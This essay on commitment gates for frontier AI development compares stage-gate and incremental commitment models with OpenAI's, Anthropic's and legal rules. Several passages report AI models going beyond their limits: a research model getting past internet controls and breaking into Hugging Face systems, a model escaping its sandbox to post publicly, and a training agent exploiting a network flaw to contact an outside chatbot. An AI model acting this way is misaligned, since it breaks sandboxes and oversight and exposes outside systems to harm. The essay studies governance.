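# Staged commitment gates in AI development and the evidence that should unlock each stage

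## What a commitment gate is and how a frontier AI model is built

A commitment gate is a decision point at which an AI developer must show agreed evidence before it spends more, trains a model further, or gives more people access to it. The idea comes from engineering and product development, where examples include Robert Cooper's stage-gate model and Barry Boehm's incremental commitment model. Both divide a large project into stages and make each stage depend on the results of the previous one. In AI, commitment gates matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

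A company that builds a frontier model commits itself in steps. Commitment here means money, access and exposure that are difficult or impossible to take back, and some steps are much easier to reverse than others. If a customer misuses a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can close the account the same day, but it can't cut off people who have downloaded a publicly released model.

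### The stages of building a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. What a developer can undo changes during research and during external deployment, so someone placing gates needs more than three stages; seven are enough.

A developer begins by forecasting what the model will be able to do, choosing its size, and securing chips, data centres and electricity. By early 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The contracts behind such systems are far larger because they also cover the computing that serves customers and run for years, which commits the developer to paying for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic, which makes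 the Claude models, listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the filing for its stock market listing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's actual spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023.

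The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and other data and learns to predict what follows. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between its artificial neurons. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In many of these tasks, the model now runs code, searches for information or operates other software, so it acts many thousands of times before anybody has decided to release it. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company had no plans to release got past the controls on its internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts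 AI models. OpenAI then tightened its rules for the research stage and now trains frontier models with no connection to the internet, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI gives three reasons for being stricter with models in research than after release. Models in research have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run far bigger set-ups than an ordinary customer would (OpenAI once put 10,000 agents, meaning copies of a model that act on their own, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics). Nobody looks at most of the models' individual actions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put a gate in the middle of training.

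Internal deployment starts when the company's own staff use the model for real work. At OpenAI, the model then leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before this happens, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and how easily a monitor can catch it when it does not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases, and cites researchers who think that governance of the internal decisions may be largely absent.

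Developers usually widen access outside the company in two steps. They first give limited access to selected testers or vetted customers. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition that writes guidance for developers, says it is baseline practice to study a frontier model in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment. A developer can keep some capabilities at this stage. For example, OpenAI offers its stronger cyber-defence and life-science abilities only to specialists it has vetted, 日本時事新聞 reported. General release then opens the model to anyone with an account, including people who want to use it to cause harm. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and every request passes through whatever filters and monitors the developer runs there.

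The last stage is publishing the weights, which many developers never do. Once the weights are online, anyone can download them, alter them and run them on their own machines.

### What a developer can take back

| Stage | What the developer commits | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and buying computing power | Money, under contracts that may run for years | It can give the capacity to another model, but payments already made are gone |
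| Pre-training | Computing time, and the existence of a file that others may want | It can halt the run or delete the file, unless someone has copied it |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | More computing time, and the model's first actions on working systems | It can return to an earlier saved version, but not reverse actions that reached the outside world |
| Internal deployment | Access to company code, messages and infrastructure | It can withdraw access within hours, though not information that has leaked |
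| Limited outside access | Exposure of a known group of users | It can withdraw access, though users keep what the model gave them |
| General release | Exposure of the public, and customers' reliance on the model | It can withdraw access, at a cost to customers that grows with time |
| Publication of weights | Permanent access for everyone | Nothing |

The entries in the right-hand column are not in order of severity. Money is the hardest early commitment to recover, but the loss falls only on the company and its investors. Theft of the model's weights can harm other people, and it becomes possible as soon as pre-training produces a usable file. When OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023, one question it asked was what malicious actors could do with stolen weights, The Decoder reported. A single gate before general release therefore does not protect against earlier theft of the weights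 or harmful actions by the model during training.

Access is reversible, within limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on its own for very long periods and that a limited group of staff used under monitoring. The model did things that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored access. This is a fair argument for small, monitored stages, because they produce evidence that testing misses while the developer can still withdraw access.

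Withdrawing access to a model does not withdraw what it has already produced. During an internal evaluation, the same model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted a new training method to a public code repository. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other participants in the contest that the repository hosts had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The method, a faster way to train a small language model, hurt nobody. If the model had posted a stolen password or working malicious code, the damage would have been done before OpenAI closed the posting.

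Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot pause access to them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get around a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training it a little further on new examples) or jailbreaking (finding requests that get past its refusals). Evidence that the safeguards work therefore counts for much less at the gate before publication than at the gate before general release, where it may count for a lot.

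### The four parts of a gate

A gate has four parts. The first is evidence, such as test results, incident records or an outside review. The second is the criterion, the condition that the evidence must meet. Someone has to write the criterion before the results come in, or the people who want to proceed will be tempted to fit it to the results. The third is the decider, the person or body that judges whether the evidence meets the criterion. The fourth is the consequence, which is what happens to the next stage if the evidence falls short.

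OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has all four, at least in outline. The evidence covers whether a model has reached a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards) and how far the safeguards reduce the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The consequence is that OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The word "sufficiently" is a weakness because it leaves much of the criterion to the decider's judgment.

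Companies have many meetings and dates that look like gates but are not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment. A weekly meeting about how the smaller runs were going would be a progress review, because nothing has to follow from it. Each evaluation is a test, which produces a result but does not determine what anyone does about it. A planned start date for the large run would be a deadline, because it would arrive whatever the results were. The large run has a gate only if it cannot begin until someone with the authority to refuse has compared the results with a condition written beforehand.

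By that standard, OpenAI's announcement describes about half a gate. It covers the evidence and the consequence, but not how much evidence of alignment would be enough or who would judge it. OpenAI may have settled both internally. But if the run eventually started, an outsider could not tell from the announcement whether it had passed or the company had granted a waiver, which is a decision to go ahead although the evidence fell short.

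An auditor can use a company's records to check whether a procedure is really a commitment gate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes in its list of evidence for auditors documented cases in which a safety framework halted or materially altered a development or deployment decision. If a procedure has run for years and never changed anything, it is probably a progress review rather than a gate. This inference is weaker if the gate is new, or if the developer prepares so well that its models pass the first time, so an auditor would also want to see what the decision-maker rejected in draft.

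### Go, hold, rework, stop

The decider can give one of four answers. "Go" means the next stage may begin, on the terms the evidence supports. "Hold" means the project waits at the gate until the developer supplies the missing evidence or safeguard. "Rework" means the developer changes the model or the plan and brings it back to the same gate. "Stop" means the attempt ends.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that comes close to this set. The company's leadership team can approve a model for release, ask for further testing or information, or require additional mitigations or improvements. The company also commits to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and no mitigation is possible. The assessment scores the framework at 75% on its go/no-go protocols and calls for more detail on who makes the decisions and when.

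Hold and rework call for different evidence. A hold leaves the model unchanged, so earlier test results still describe it. Rework changes the model, so some tests have to be repeated; otherwise the decider would be relying on results for the old version. When OpenAI repaired its long-running model, it trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, then replayed situations in which the old version had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

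A company that commits to stopping must also specify which activity it will stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting deployment separately from conditions for halting development. If a company cancels a release but continues training, it addresses the danger from customers but not the danger of theft or of what the model may do inside the company's own systems.

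### Spending gates and safety gates

Some gates protect money and others protect people outside the company. At a spending gate, decision-makers judge whether the next stage is worth its cost. If they are wrong, the loss falls on the company and its investors, who agreed to take that sort of risk. At a safety gate, decision-makers judge whether the next stage is acceptable to the people it may harm, most of whom will never know about the decision.

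The same result can justify going ahead at a spending gate and stopping at a safety gate. A model that has become very good at finding flaws in software is a commercial success and, for the same reason, a possible weapon. The two gates also call for different decision-makers. Whoever owns the budget is the natural person to judge a spending gate, and may reasonably act on thin evidence because the company is risking its own money. At a safety gate, the budget owner has a stake in one answer and would be risking other people's safety.

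Safety gates also cost money, which puts the two kinds of gate in conflict. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its tighter security. While a model is on hold, its developer must still pay for chips and data centres. A developer can still place both gates at the same point, such as before a large training run, if it writes a separate criterion for each and does not let a strong result on one make up for a weak result on the other.

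## The stage-gate and incremental commitment models

Robert Cooper, a business professor, first used the term "Stage-Gate" in print in 1988. That same year Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published the spiral model he had developed at the aerospace company TRW, and the incremental commitment model later grew out of it. Both men designed gates to control spending. Cooper wanted companies to stop funding new products that would fail in the market, while Boehm wanted them to stop paying for large computer systems before anyone knew whether the systems could work. Boehm's later work contains a rule about missing evidence that works equally well for safety gates.

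### Cooper's stages and gates

The current version of the model, which Cooper sets out in *The Stage-Gate Model*, has five stages after an initial search for ideas. In the concept stage, a team does quick desk research to see whether an idea looks attractive and feasible. For the business case, it interviews customers, studies the technology and works out the finances. It then develops a working prototype, tests the product with customers while the factory makes trial runs, and launches it. A gate comes before each stage, and each stage costs more than the last.

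The team comes to a gate with its deliverables, such as research findings, a financial analysis and a plan for the next stage. Senior managers, whom Cooper calls gatekeepers, compare these with the gate's criteria. They decide whether the project should go ahead and, if so, give the team a budget, staff, a timetable and a date for the next gate.

Cooper's four decisions are Go, Kill, Hold and Recycle. In *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, Cooper and Edgett (2012) use "Hold" for a project that passes but has to wait because the timing is wrong or because better projects need the same people. When the evidence is missing or poor, the gatekeepers instead choose "Recycle" and the team tries again.

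Cooper's criteria come in two kinds, must-meet and should-meet. A must-meet criterion is a yes-or-no question, and a single "no" can end the project. Should-meet criteria are desirable qualities that gatekeepers score, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Stage-Gate, a company that sells training in the model, lists six standard criteria: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's existing strengths, and financial reward against risk. In one of Cooper's examples, the gatekeepers each score the project, view all the scores together and debate the differences, and the project passes with 65 out of 100. A safety criterion has to be a must-meet, so that excellent commercial prospects can't make up for poor safeguards.

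The US Department of Energy adapted the stage-gate model for its research on energy-saving industrial technology and published the rules in the Industrial Technologies Program's *Stage-Gate Innovation Management Guidelines* (2007). The program names the gatekeepers when a project begins and sets each gate's criteria in advance. A project can be in only one stage at a time and can't skip any. It may enter the process late only if it already meets the criteria of every earlier gate. This last rule would be useful for an AI developer that buys or adapts somebody else's model, because the developer would have to make sure the model met the earlier criteria. However, the program called its process "not a rigid set of rules to be followed without exception", a description that leaves room for waivers but doesn't specify who may grant them.

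### Gates without teeth

Cooper complains mainly that companies adopt his model's gates but almost never stop a project at them. Projects look good at the beginning, so managers approve many of them. By the time bad news arrives, a project has momentum from office politics, enthusiasm and the money already spent on it (a later section covers experiments on this sunk-cost bias). Cooper compares stopping a project then to halting an express train. In many of the firms he investigated, managers had never intended to kill a project after the first approval, so the later gates were only update meetings. He also describes "hollow" Go decisions, in which managers approve a project without assigning anyone to work on it.

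The problem is common. In about half of the 211 businesses that Cooper and Edgett surveyed, gate meetings did not produce decisions.

Cooper's remedies are tougher criteria that everyone can see, a rule that a Go decision must commit people and money immediately, and a system of red flags. Under the red-flag system, the project leader must immediately report a sharp fall in expected sales or a technical obstacle, and the gatekeepers may then hold an emergency gate meeting. An AI developer could copy this system almost unchanged, for example by requiring a new gate review whenever a model in training does something that its evaluations missed.

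He also recommends tracking a productivity index, which is the project's estimated value divided by the work still needed to finish it. The index excludes money already spent, so it avoids the sunk-cost error. But it rises as the remaining work shrinks, so a mediocre project that is nearly finished can look like an excellent investment. This is correct accounting for a spending gate, but it makes spending gates easier to pass towards the end of a project. A safety gate has to become harder to pass at that point, because the AI developer is about to expose the most people to its model.

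Cooper has since moved away from tough gates. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, argue that AI tools have made prototypes and tests so cheap that companies learn more by building than by deliberating. They want gatekeepers to give a "Conditional Go", followed by quick rounds of testing, unless there is a good reason not to move ahead. They acknowledge that this can produce what critics of fast software methods call a "perpetual-go machine". To guard against this, they propose a dashboard of live figures on each project, so that gatekeepers can call a review when the figures turn bad, but they could not find a company selling one for new-product development. The proposal also moves the burden of proof, because a team with no evidence proceeds by default, whereas a traditional gate would send it back to get some.

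### From the spiral to incremental commitment

Boehm started from the waterfall method, in which a customer and a developer agree on all the requirements, then design the system, then build it. *Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes how this method went wrong at TRW in the early 1980s. A government client wanted an information system for more than a thousand users, and the contract required it to respond within one second. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the designers calculated that meeting the one-second limit would take more than 25 minicomputers running a custom design and cost nearly $100 million. The two sides built a prototype and tested it with users only after this estimate. A four-second response time satisfied the users 90% of the time, and a system that slow would cost $30 million.

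In the spiral model, a project repeats a cycle several times. Each time, the team sets objectives, compares alternatives, identifies the largest risks, works to reduce them (often by building a prototype), and asks stakeholders to commit to another cycle. A TRW team using this model would have tested the one-second requirement before putting it in a contract.

The original spiral model had no fixed points for stakeholders to commit. Boehm and his colleagues added three, called anchor point milestones. At the first, stakeholders agree to fund the system's design. At the second, they agree to fund building it and supporting it through its life. At the third, they agree to fund putting it into operation. Boehm compared the three milestones to getting engaged, getting married and having a first child.

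A committee of the US National Academies then combined the spiral model with work on human factors to create the incremental commitment model, which appeared in the National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007). It has five phases, with a review before each one. *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* (Boehm, Lane and colleagues, 2014) keeps this structure but renames the third phase from "architecting" to "foundations".

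| Review | What it opens | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A first look at the need and the possible scope | A plan, which can fit on one page if little is at stake |
| Valuation | Comparison of options and their costs | Results of the exploration and a plan for the next phase |
| Foundations | Detailed design | Evidence that at least one combination of design and plan would work |
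| Development | Building the system | Evidence that the particular design chosen will work |
| Operations | Putting the system into use | Evidence that the people, training, facilities and budgets are ready |

Later reviews demand more because stakeholders are committing more. The National Research Council estimated that this commitment typically grows by a factor of 2 to 10 between the exploration review and the development review, and that the step from development to operations can be much larger. It gave the operations review a different focus because an inadequate system can do far more damage in use than as a design.

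### Four findings about risk

At each review, the stakeholders reach one of four findings, each of which leads to a different path for the project. If the risk is negligible, the project can skip the analysis otherwise required. *High Maturity Is Not A Procrustean Bed* (Boehm, Turner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a simple business application built on a software package that has already worked on harder jobs, where the team can go straight from exploration to development.

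If the risk is acceptable, the project proceeds to the next phase. In one example, a phone maker wants to put a retina scanner in its next model. The hardware might not fit together, and the scanner might not be safe for the user. But the company can postpone the scanner to the following model, so it is reasonable to proceed and deal with the risks along the way.

A project with a high but addressable risk is sent back. In the model's example, the developers of a safety-critical system arrive at the foundations review with too little evidence of safety, so the reviewers return the project to the valuation phase, where the developers have to produce a safety case and analyse how the system could fail. The lack of evidence is enough to stop the project from going forward, even though nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

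If the risk is too high and nothing can be done about it, the stakeholders change the project's scope or end it. They can do this before the next review.

The model doesn't define the boundaries between its risk findings. Boehm, Lane and Koolmanojwong (2009), in *A Risk-Driven Process Decision Table to Guide System Development Rigor*, acknowledge that at the same level of risk, stakeholders who like risk will tend to go forward or skip a phase, while cautious ones would extend the previous phase or give up. That freedom is sensible for a company risking its own money, but at a safety gate it means the choice of reviewers can decide the outcome, unless someone has fixed the boundary between "acceptable" and "high" before the reviewers meet.

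### The stud poker comparison

Boehm explained incremental commitment by comparing it to stud poker. A player puts in a couple of chips and gets two cards, one face down and one face up. If the cards are poor, the player drops out and has lost very little. With two aces, the player will probably bet heavily, though less so if opponents are showing the other two. In every round, the player decides whether the information in the next card is worth the price of staying in. Boehm contrasted this with the US Department of Defense, which committed a programme's full funding on very incomplete early information, like a player who bets every chip on the first two cards.

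As in a staged project, the player's early payments buy information, and the player keeps the right to stop. That right has its own value, called option value, which a later section calculates. Cooper uses the same comparison for his own model, in which the bets get bigger as the player learns more.

It also shows when staging is pointless. If the next card would not change the player's decision, the player has no reason to pay for it separately. Similarly, a developer that intends to release a model whatever the limited trial shows has fully committed by the time the trial starts.

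### Evidence as a deliverable

The most useful part of Boehm's model for AI is its treatment of evidence. In the incremental commitment model, evidence that the project can work is itself a main deliverable ("first-class", in Boehm, Lane and colleagues' term), which the developer must produce and independent experts must check. In an ordinary software project, the deliverables are items such as designs, plans and code, and the team prepares a presentation about them when a review is due. The evidence in Boehm's model must show that a system built to the specified design would meet its requirements, work as its operators intend, stay within budget and schedule, earn a viable return, and reasonably satisfy every stakeholder who could make the project fail.

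In the review process that the National Research Council described, the developer sends the evidence to the experts and stakeholders before the meeting. The developer must list any gaps in the evidence as risks, with a plan for managing each one. The reviewers look for gaps that the developer missed and report them early enough for the developer to respond. At the meeting, the developer offers more evidence or better plans, and the stakeholders choose among the four findings.

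*Applying the Incremental Commitment Model to Brownfield System Development* (2009) gives an example of what counts as evidence. If a safety-critical system has to finish a task within one second, the developer should show that the design will do it, using prototypes, benchmarks or simulations under realistic workloads. A promise to "build it now and tune it later" isn't evidence, though it would generally be fine if the system were not critical and users would put up with three seconds.

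Boehm's rule counts a gap in the evidence as a risk, which gives teams less reason to skip awkward tests. If reviewers look only at the results in front of them, a project that skipped a test looks better than one that ran it and found a problem. Under Boehm's rule, the skipped test goes on the list of risks, and reviewers can send the project back if the gap is large enough. An AI company that ran out of time to test whether a model could help with biological weapons would have to record "unknown" as a risk, and could not report that it had found no cause for concern.

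The loophole is that the developer may answer a gap in the evidence with a risk-management plan, which takes much less work to write than a test takes to run. Boehm recognized this danger and included "impeccable spiral plans with no commitment to managing the risks identified" in his list of practices that look like the spiral model but aren't. For a safety gate, it would be sensible to accept a plan in place of evidence only where the next stage is easy to reverse.

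Boehm, Lane and colleagues also published a checklist, the *Evidence Evaluation Framework*, as an appendix to their book. It groups questions under goals and critical success factors. Three of the questions about users' needs, slightly shortened, are:

- Has the team identified the key performance parameters in clear terms that the system's users can understand?
- Has the team developed a concept of operations showing that people can run the system under both normal and abnormal workloads, and still meet the response times?
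- Has the team used modelling and simulation to verify that the system can meet its goals?

The last two are better gate questions than the first, because a team can answer the first with a well-written document but has to demonstrate something to answer the others. The reference to abnormal workloads also matters, since a system that works under normal conditions may still fail under unusual ones.

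| | Stage-gate | Incremental commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | Whether the project is ready for the next stage and still a good investment | How much risk remains, given the evidence that the design will work |
| Whether stages may overlap | Tasks overlap within a stage, and Cooper allows circling back; the Industrial Technologies Program allows one stage at a time and no skipping | Yes; teams can skip phases when the risk is negligible, and can design one version while building another |
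| How much the sponsor commits at once | Staff and money for the next stage | Resources for the next phase, with the biggest jump usually at operations |
| What happens when evidence is thin | Gatekeepers send the team back or, under Cooper and Zhao's proposal, let it continue on conditions | The developer lists the gap as a risk, and reviewers accept it, send the project back or end it |

### Whether gated projects do better

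The evidence that gates improve results is weaker than their popularity suggests. Cooper cites one study in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used Stage-Gate, and a later one in which about 54% of firms worldwide used it or something similar. These figures show that managers have adopted the method, and perhaps that they like it, but they don't measure whether it improves results.

The most detailed numbers come from Cooper and Edgett. They sent a long questionnaire to members of a benchmarking organisation who had shown an interest in product innovation, and to the mailing list of the Product Development Institute, which they run. After discarding small organisations and unusable answers, they had 211 businesses. Respondents rated their own business from 0 to 10 on how productive its spending on new products was, how well it met its sales objectives and how well it met its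 profit objectives. The "best performers" (12.9%) scored at least 7 on two of these measures and at least 4 on the third, while the "worst" (17.4%) scored 3 or less on two.

Of the best performers, 90% had a clearly defined development process, compared with 44.4% of the worst. About three times as many of the best said they really used it (60% against 18.5%), and 85% of the best had written criteria for continuing or killing a project, compared with about a quarter of the worst. Many of the worst performers thus had a process, but fewer said they used it or had such criteria, which fits the distinction between a gate and a progress review.

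The study doesn't show that gates made the best performers successful. The same person usually rated both the business and its process, and someone who thinks the business is doing well will probably rate its process generously too. Success may also have come first, since a profitable company may be able to afford a careful process that a struggling one has to skip. The respondents were already interested in the subject, and the authors earn their living from the method. The groups were also small. The figures for the best performers are nearly all multiples of 5%, as they would be for a group of 20, so one business answering differently would have moved each figure by five points.

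Claims about speed have a similar problem. The Industrial Technologies Program told its managers that a well-run process could shorten time to market by 30% or more, and its only reference for the number was a page on a Stage-Gate website.

Boehm, Turner and colleagues looked at 20 software projects that expert panels had chosen for awards between 2002 and 2005. Of these, 15 had committed to the system in increments, 14 had used risk to guide development, and 16 had worked on requirements, design and other elements at the same time. But there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from these counts whether the practices helped. If three quarters of failed projects had also committed in increments, for example, that practice would have made no difference. The awards also came before the model was published in 2007, so although the projects can support its principles, they could not have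 tested its reviews.

*Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) argues that strict controls can keep a team from learning during a project and so hurt the most novel products. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (Robey, Hellman and colleagues, 2019) concludes that inexperienced teams benefit from more structure and experienced ones from more flexibility, although even the most expert teams benefit from some structure. Frontier AI developers have experienced teams and novel products, so both results suggest that heavy spending gates would serve them badly. Neither result tells us much about safety gates, because both papers concern how well the product or project does, not whether it hurts anyone.

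Cooper himself now doubts that gates have improved decisions much. He and Zhao say that only 30% of the projects that companies approve for development succeed in the market, which they call worse than tossing a coin. That comparison is unfair because choosing at random would also succeed only 30% of the time if only 30% of the candidates were good. The figure also leaves out the projects that gatekeepers rejected, which may have been much worse. Neither Cooper and Edgett nor Boehm's group compared similar projects with and without gates, which is what it would take to find out whether gates work.

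An AI developer therefore can't justify its gates by pointing to the record of gated product development. The poker analogy offers a better argument, which is that a developer loses less if it discovers a problem before a large commitment than after it.

### What fails to carry over to AI

Both models chiefly protect the people paying for the project. None of Stage-Gate's six criteria covers possible injury to people who never bought the product. Boehm's method for deciding how much testing is enough has the same limit. He defines risk exposure as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. More testing lowers the exposure from defects but raises the exposure from reaching the market late, and the company should ship when the sum of the two is lowest. Boehm noted that this point comes much later for a nuclear power plant than for an internet start-up. But both losses are the company's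 own lost profits, so if most of the harm from a defect falls on third parties, the calculation omits most of it and a company that follows the method will stop testing too early.

The incremental commitment model does more to include outsiders. The National Research Council named the public among the stakeholders whose needs a system should satisfy. But the model gives a say at the reviews to "success-critical" stakeholders, who matter because they can refuse to cooperate or fight back if ignored. The future victim of a cyberattack has no such power over an AI company, and the model does not provide for the representative that person would need at the gate.

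The poker comparison fails for a related reason. A poker player bets only their own chips and turning over a card harms nobody, but an AI developer finds out what a model can do by training and running it. Training creates weights that a thief could copy, and running the model with tools lets it act on other people's systems. The OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while the company was still gathering information, the step Boehm compares to paying to see another card.

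Cooper and Zhao's default of Conditional Go is even harder to transfer. They describe markets as "customer laboratories" where companies learn by deploying. This can be reasonable for a small, monitored release that the developer can withdraw. Publishing weights on this basis would be reckless, because there is no later round in which to correct a mistake. The National Research Council had already warned that methods that leave shortfalls for the next version are unacceptable for safety-critical systems.

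The models also assume that developers can say beforehand what the product should do. Cooper's teams define the product in the business case, before development starts. Boehm and the National Research Council, by contrast, insisted that nobody can fully specify a complex system in advance, and they wanted teams to discover requirements through prototypes. But by the development review, the team has a specified design, and the experts check whether a system built to that design would meet its requirements. An engineer can often check this by analysis, because the design largely determines what the system does.

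The design of a frontier model, meaning its size, training data and training method, does not settle its abilities in this way. Developers can forecast some of them, but they learn the rest by testing the model after training, and sometimes only after people have started using it. Feasibility evidence is also limited to showing whether a system will meet all its requirements, while the danger from a frontier model often comes from an ability that nobody asked for, such as skill at breaking into computers that developed along with skill at programming. A model could meet every requirement its developer wrote and still be too dangerous to release, so the evidence at a safety gate has to include a search for abilities that are not in the specification.

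## Where AI companies and laws place gates, and who decides

Frontier AI companies have written most of their own gates, and the firmest come just before a model's public release. The chief executive makes the final decision at OpenAI, while the chief executive and one colleague make it together at Anthropic. Governments have added three sets of rules: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act; California's SB 53; and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. These rules mostly require developers to document, publish or report their decisions.

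The table compares the rules of two companies, and the European and Californian rules, across the seven stages of development.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and buying computing power | No gate | No gate | EU: the developer notifies the Commission once it knows a model will pass the computing threshold |
| Pre-training | Security controls at the High threshold, full safeguards at Critical | No fixed gate | EU code: evaluations at points the developer sets |
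| Reinforcement learning with tools | The same, plus compulsory monitoring since August 2026 | No fixed gate | The same |
| Internal deployment | A safety review of the model and its safeguards | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model already in use poses significantly more risk | California: regular summaries to the state of the risks from internal use |
| Limited outside access | The same review as for general release | No separate rule | No separate rule |
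| General release | An advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides | A published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | EU code: a report to the regulator; California: a public report |
| Publication of weights | A new review | No separate rule | The same as for general release |

Having no safety gate on buying computing power is defensible, because chips do no harm until someone trains a model on them. The limited coverage of pre-training is harder to defend, because Anthropic's policy doesn't schedule a decision for the point when a model's weights become worth stealing.

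### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model could automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A Critical model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended systems, without human help.

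At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must have them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and it committed to halt development of any Critical model until it had. The company would therefore be writing the criterion when it already had a model to judge, which is what writing criteria in advance is supposed to prevent.

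The framework covers internal deployment unevenly. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it at large scale. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls as required safeguards, although a model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company.

The rule about changed conditions is better. OpenAI must review a model again if a significant change in how people can use it, such as publishing the weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, means the old reports no longer apply. Without this rule, a company could get approval for a fairly safe kind of access and then rely on that approval for a dangerous one.

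In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that outside organisations would take part. The revision does not seem to have appeared by early December. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to designate its Astra model as Critical, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. (A later section covers the Astra case.) At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training.

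OpenAI has nevertheless changed its practices. In November it said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment, and that the company may stop training or abandon a release if the evidence falls short, 日本時事新聞 reported. This gives internal deployment a real gate. But OpenAI announced it in a description of current practice, which is easier to change quietly than a numbered framework with a change log.

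Research also has an emergency gate, triggered by monitoring. OpenAI explained in August that an automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly makes a pause the default when they are uncertain, but the time limit may be hard to meet. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute limit to apply, the teams far exceeded it. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until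 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

A rule that depends on a capability threshold can leave a dangerous model without safeguards if the developer underestimates it, as happened in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's monitoring rule now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of a model called Sol. The threshold is lower, but applying it still requires an estimate of what a model can do.

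### Anthropic's reports on a calendar

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its threshold-based policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0. The current version, 3.4, is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and made only limited changes to the previous version. The old policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. A later section covers why the company gave up that commitment.

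Anthropic's main document is now the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. The report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. For each threat, the company has to describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

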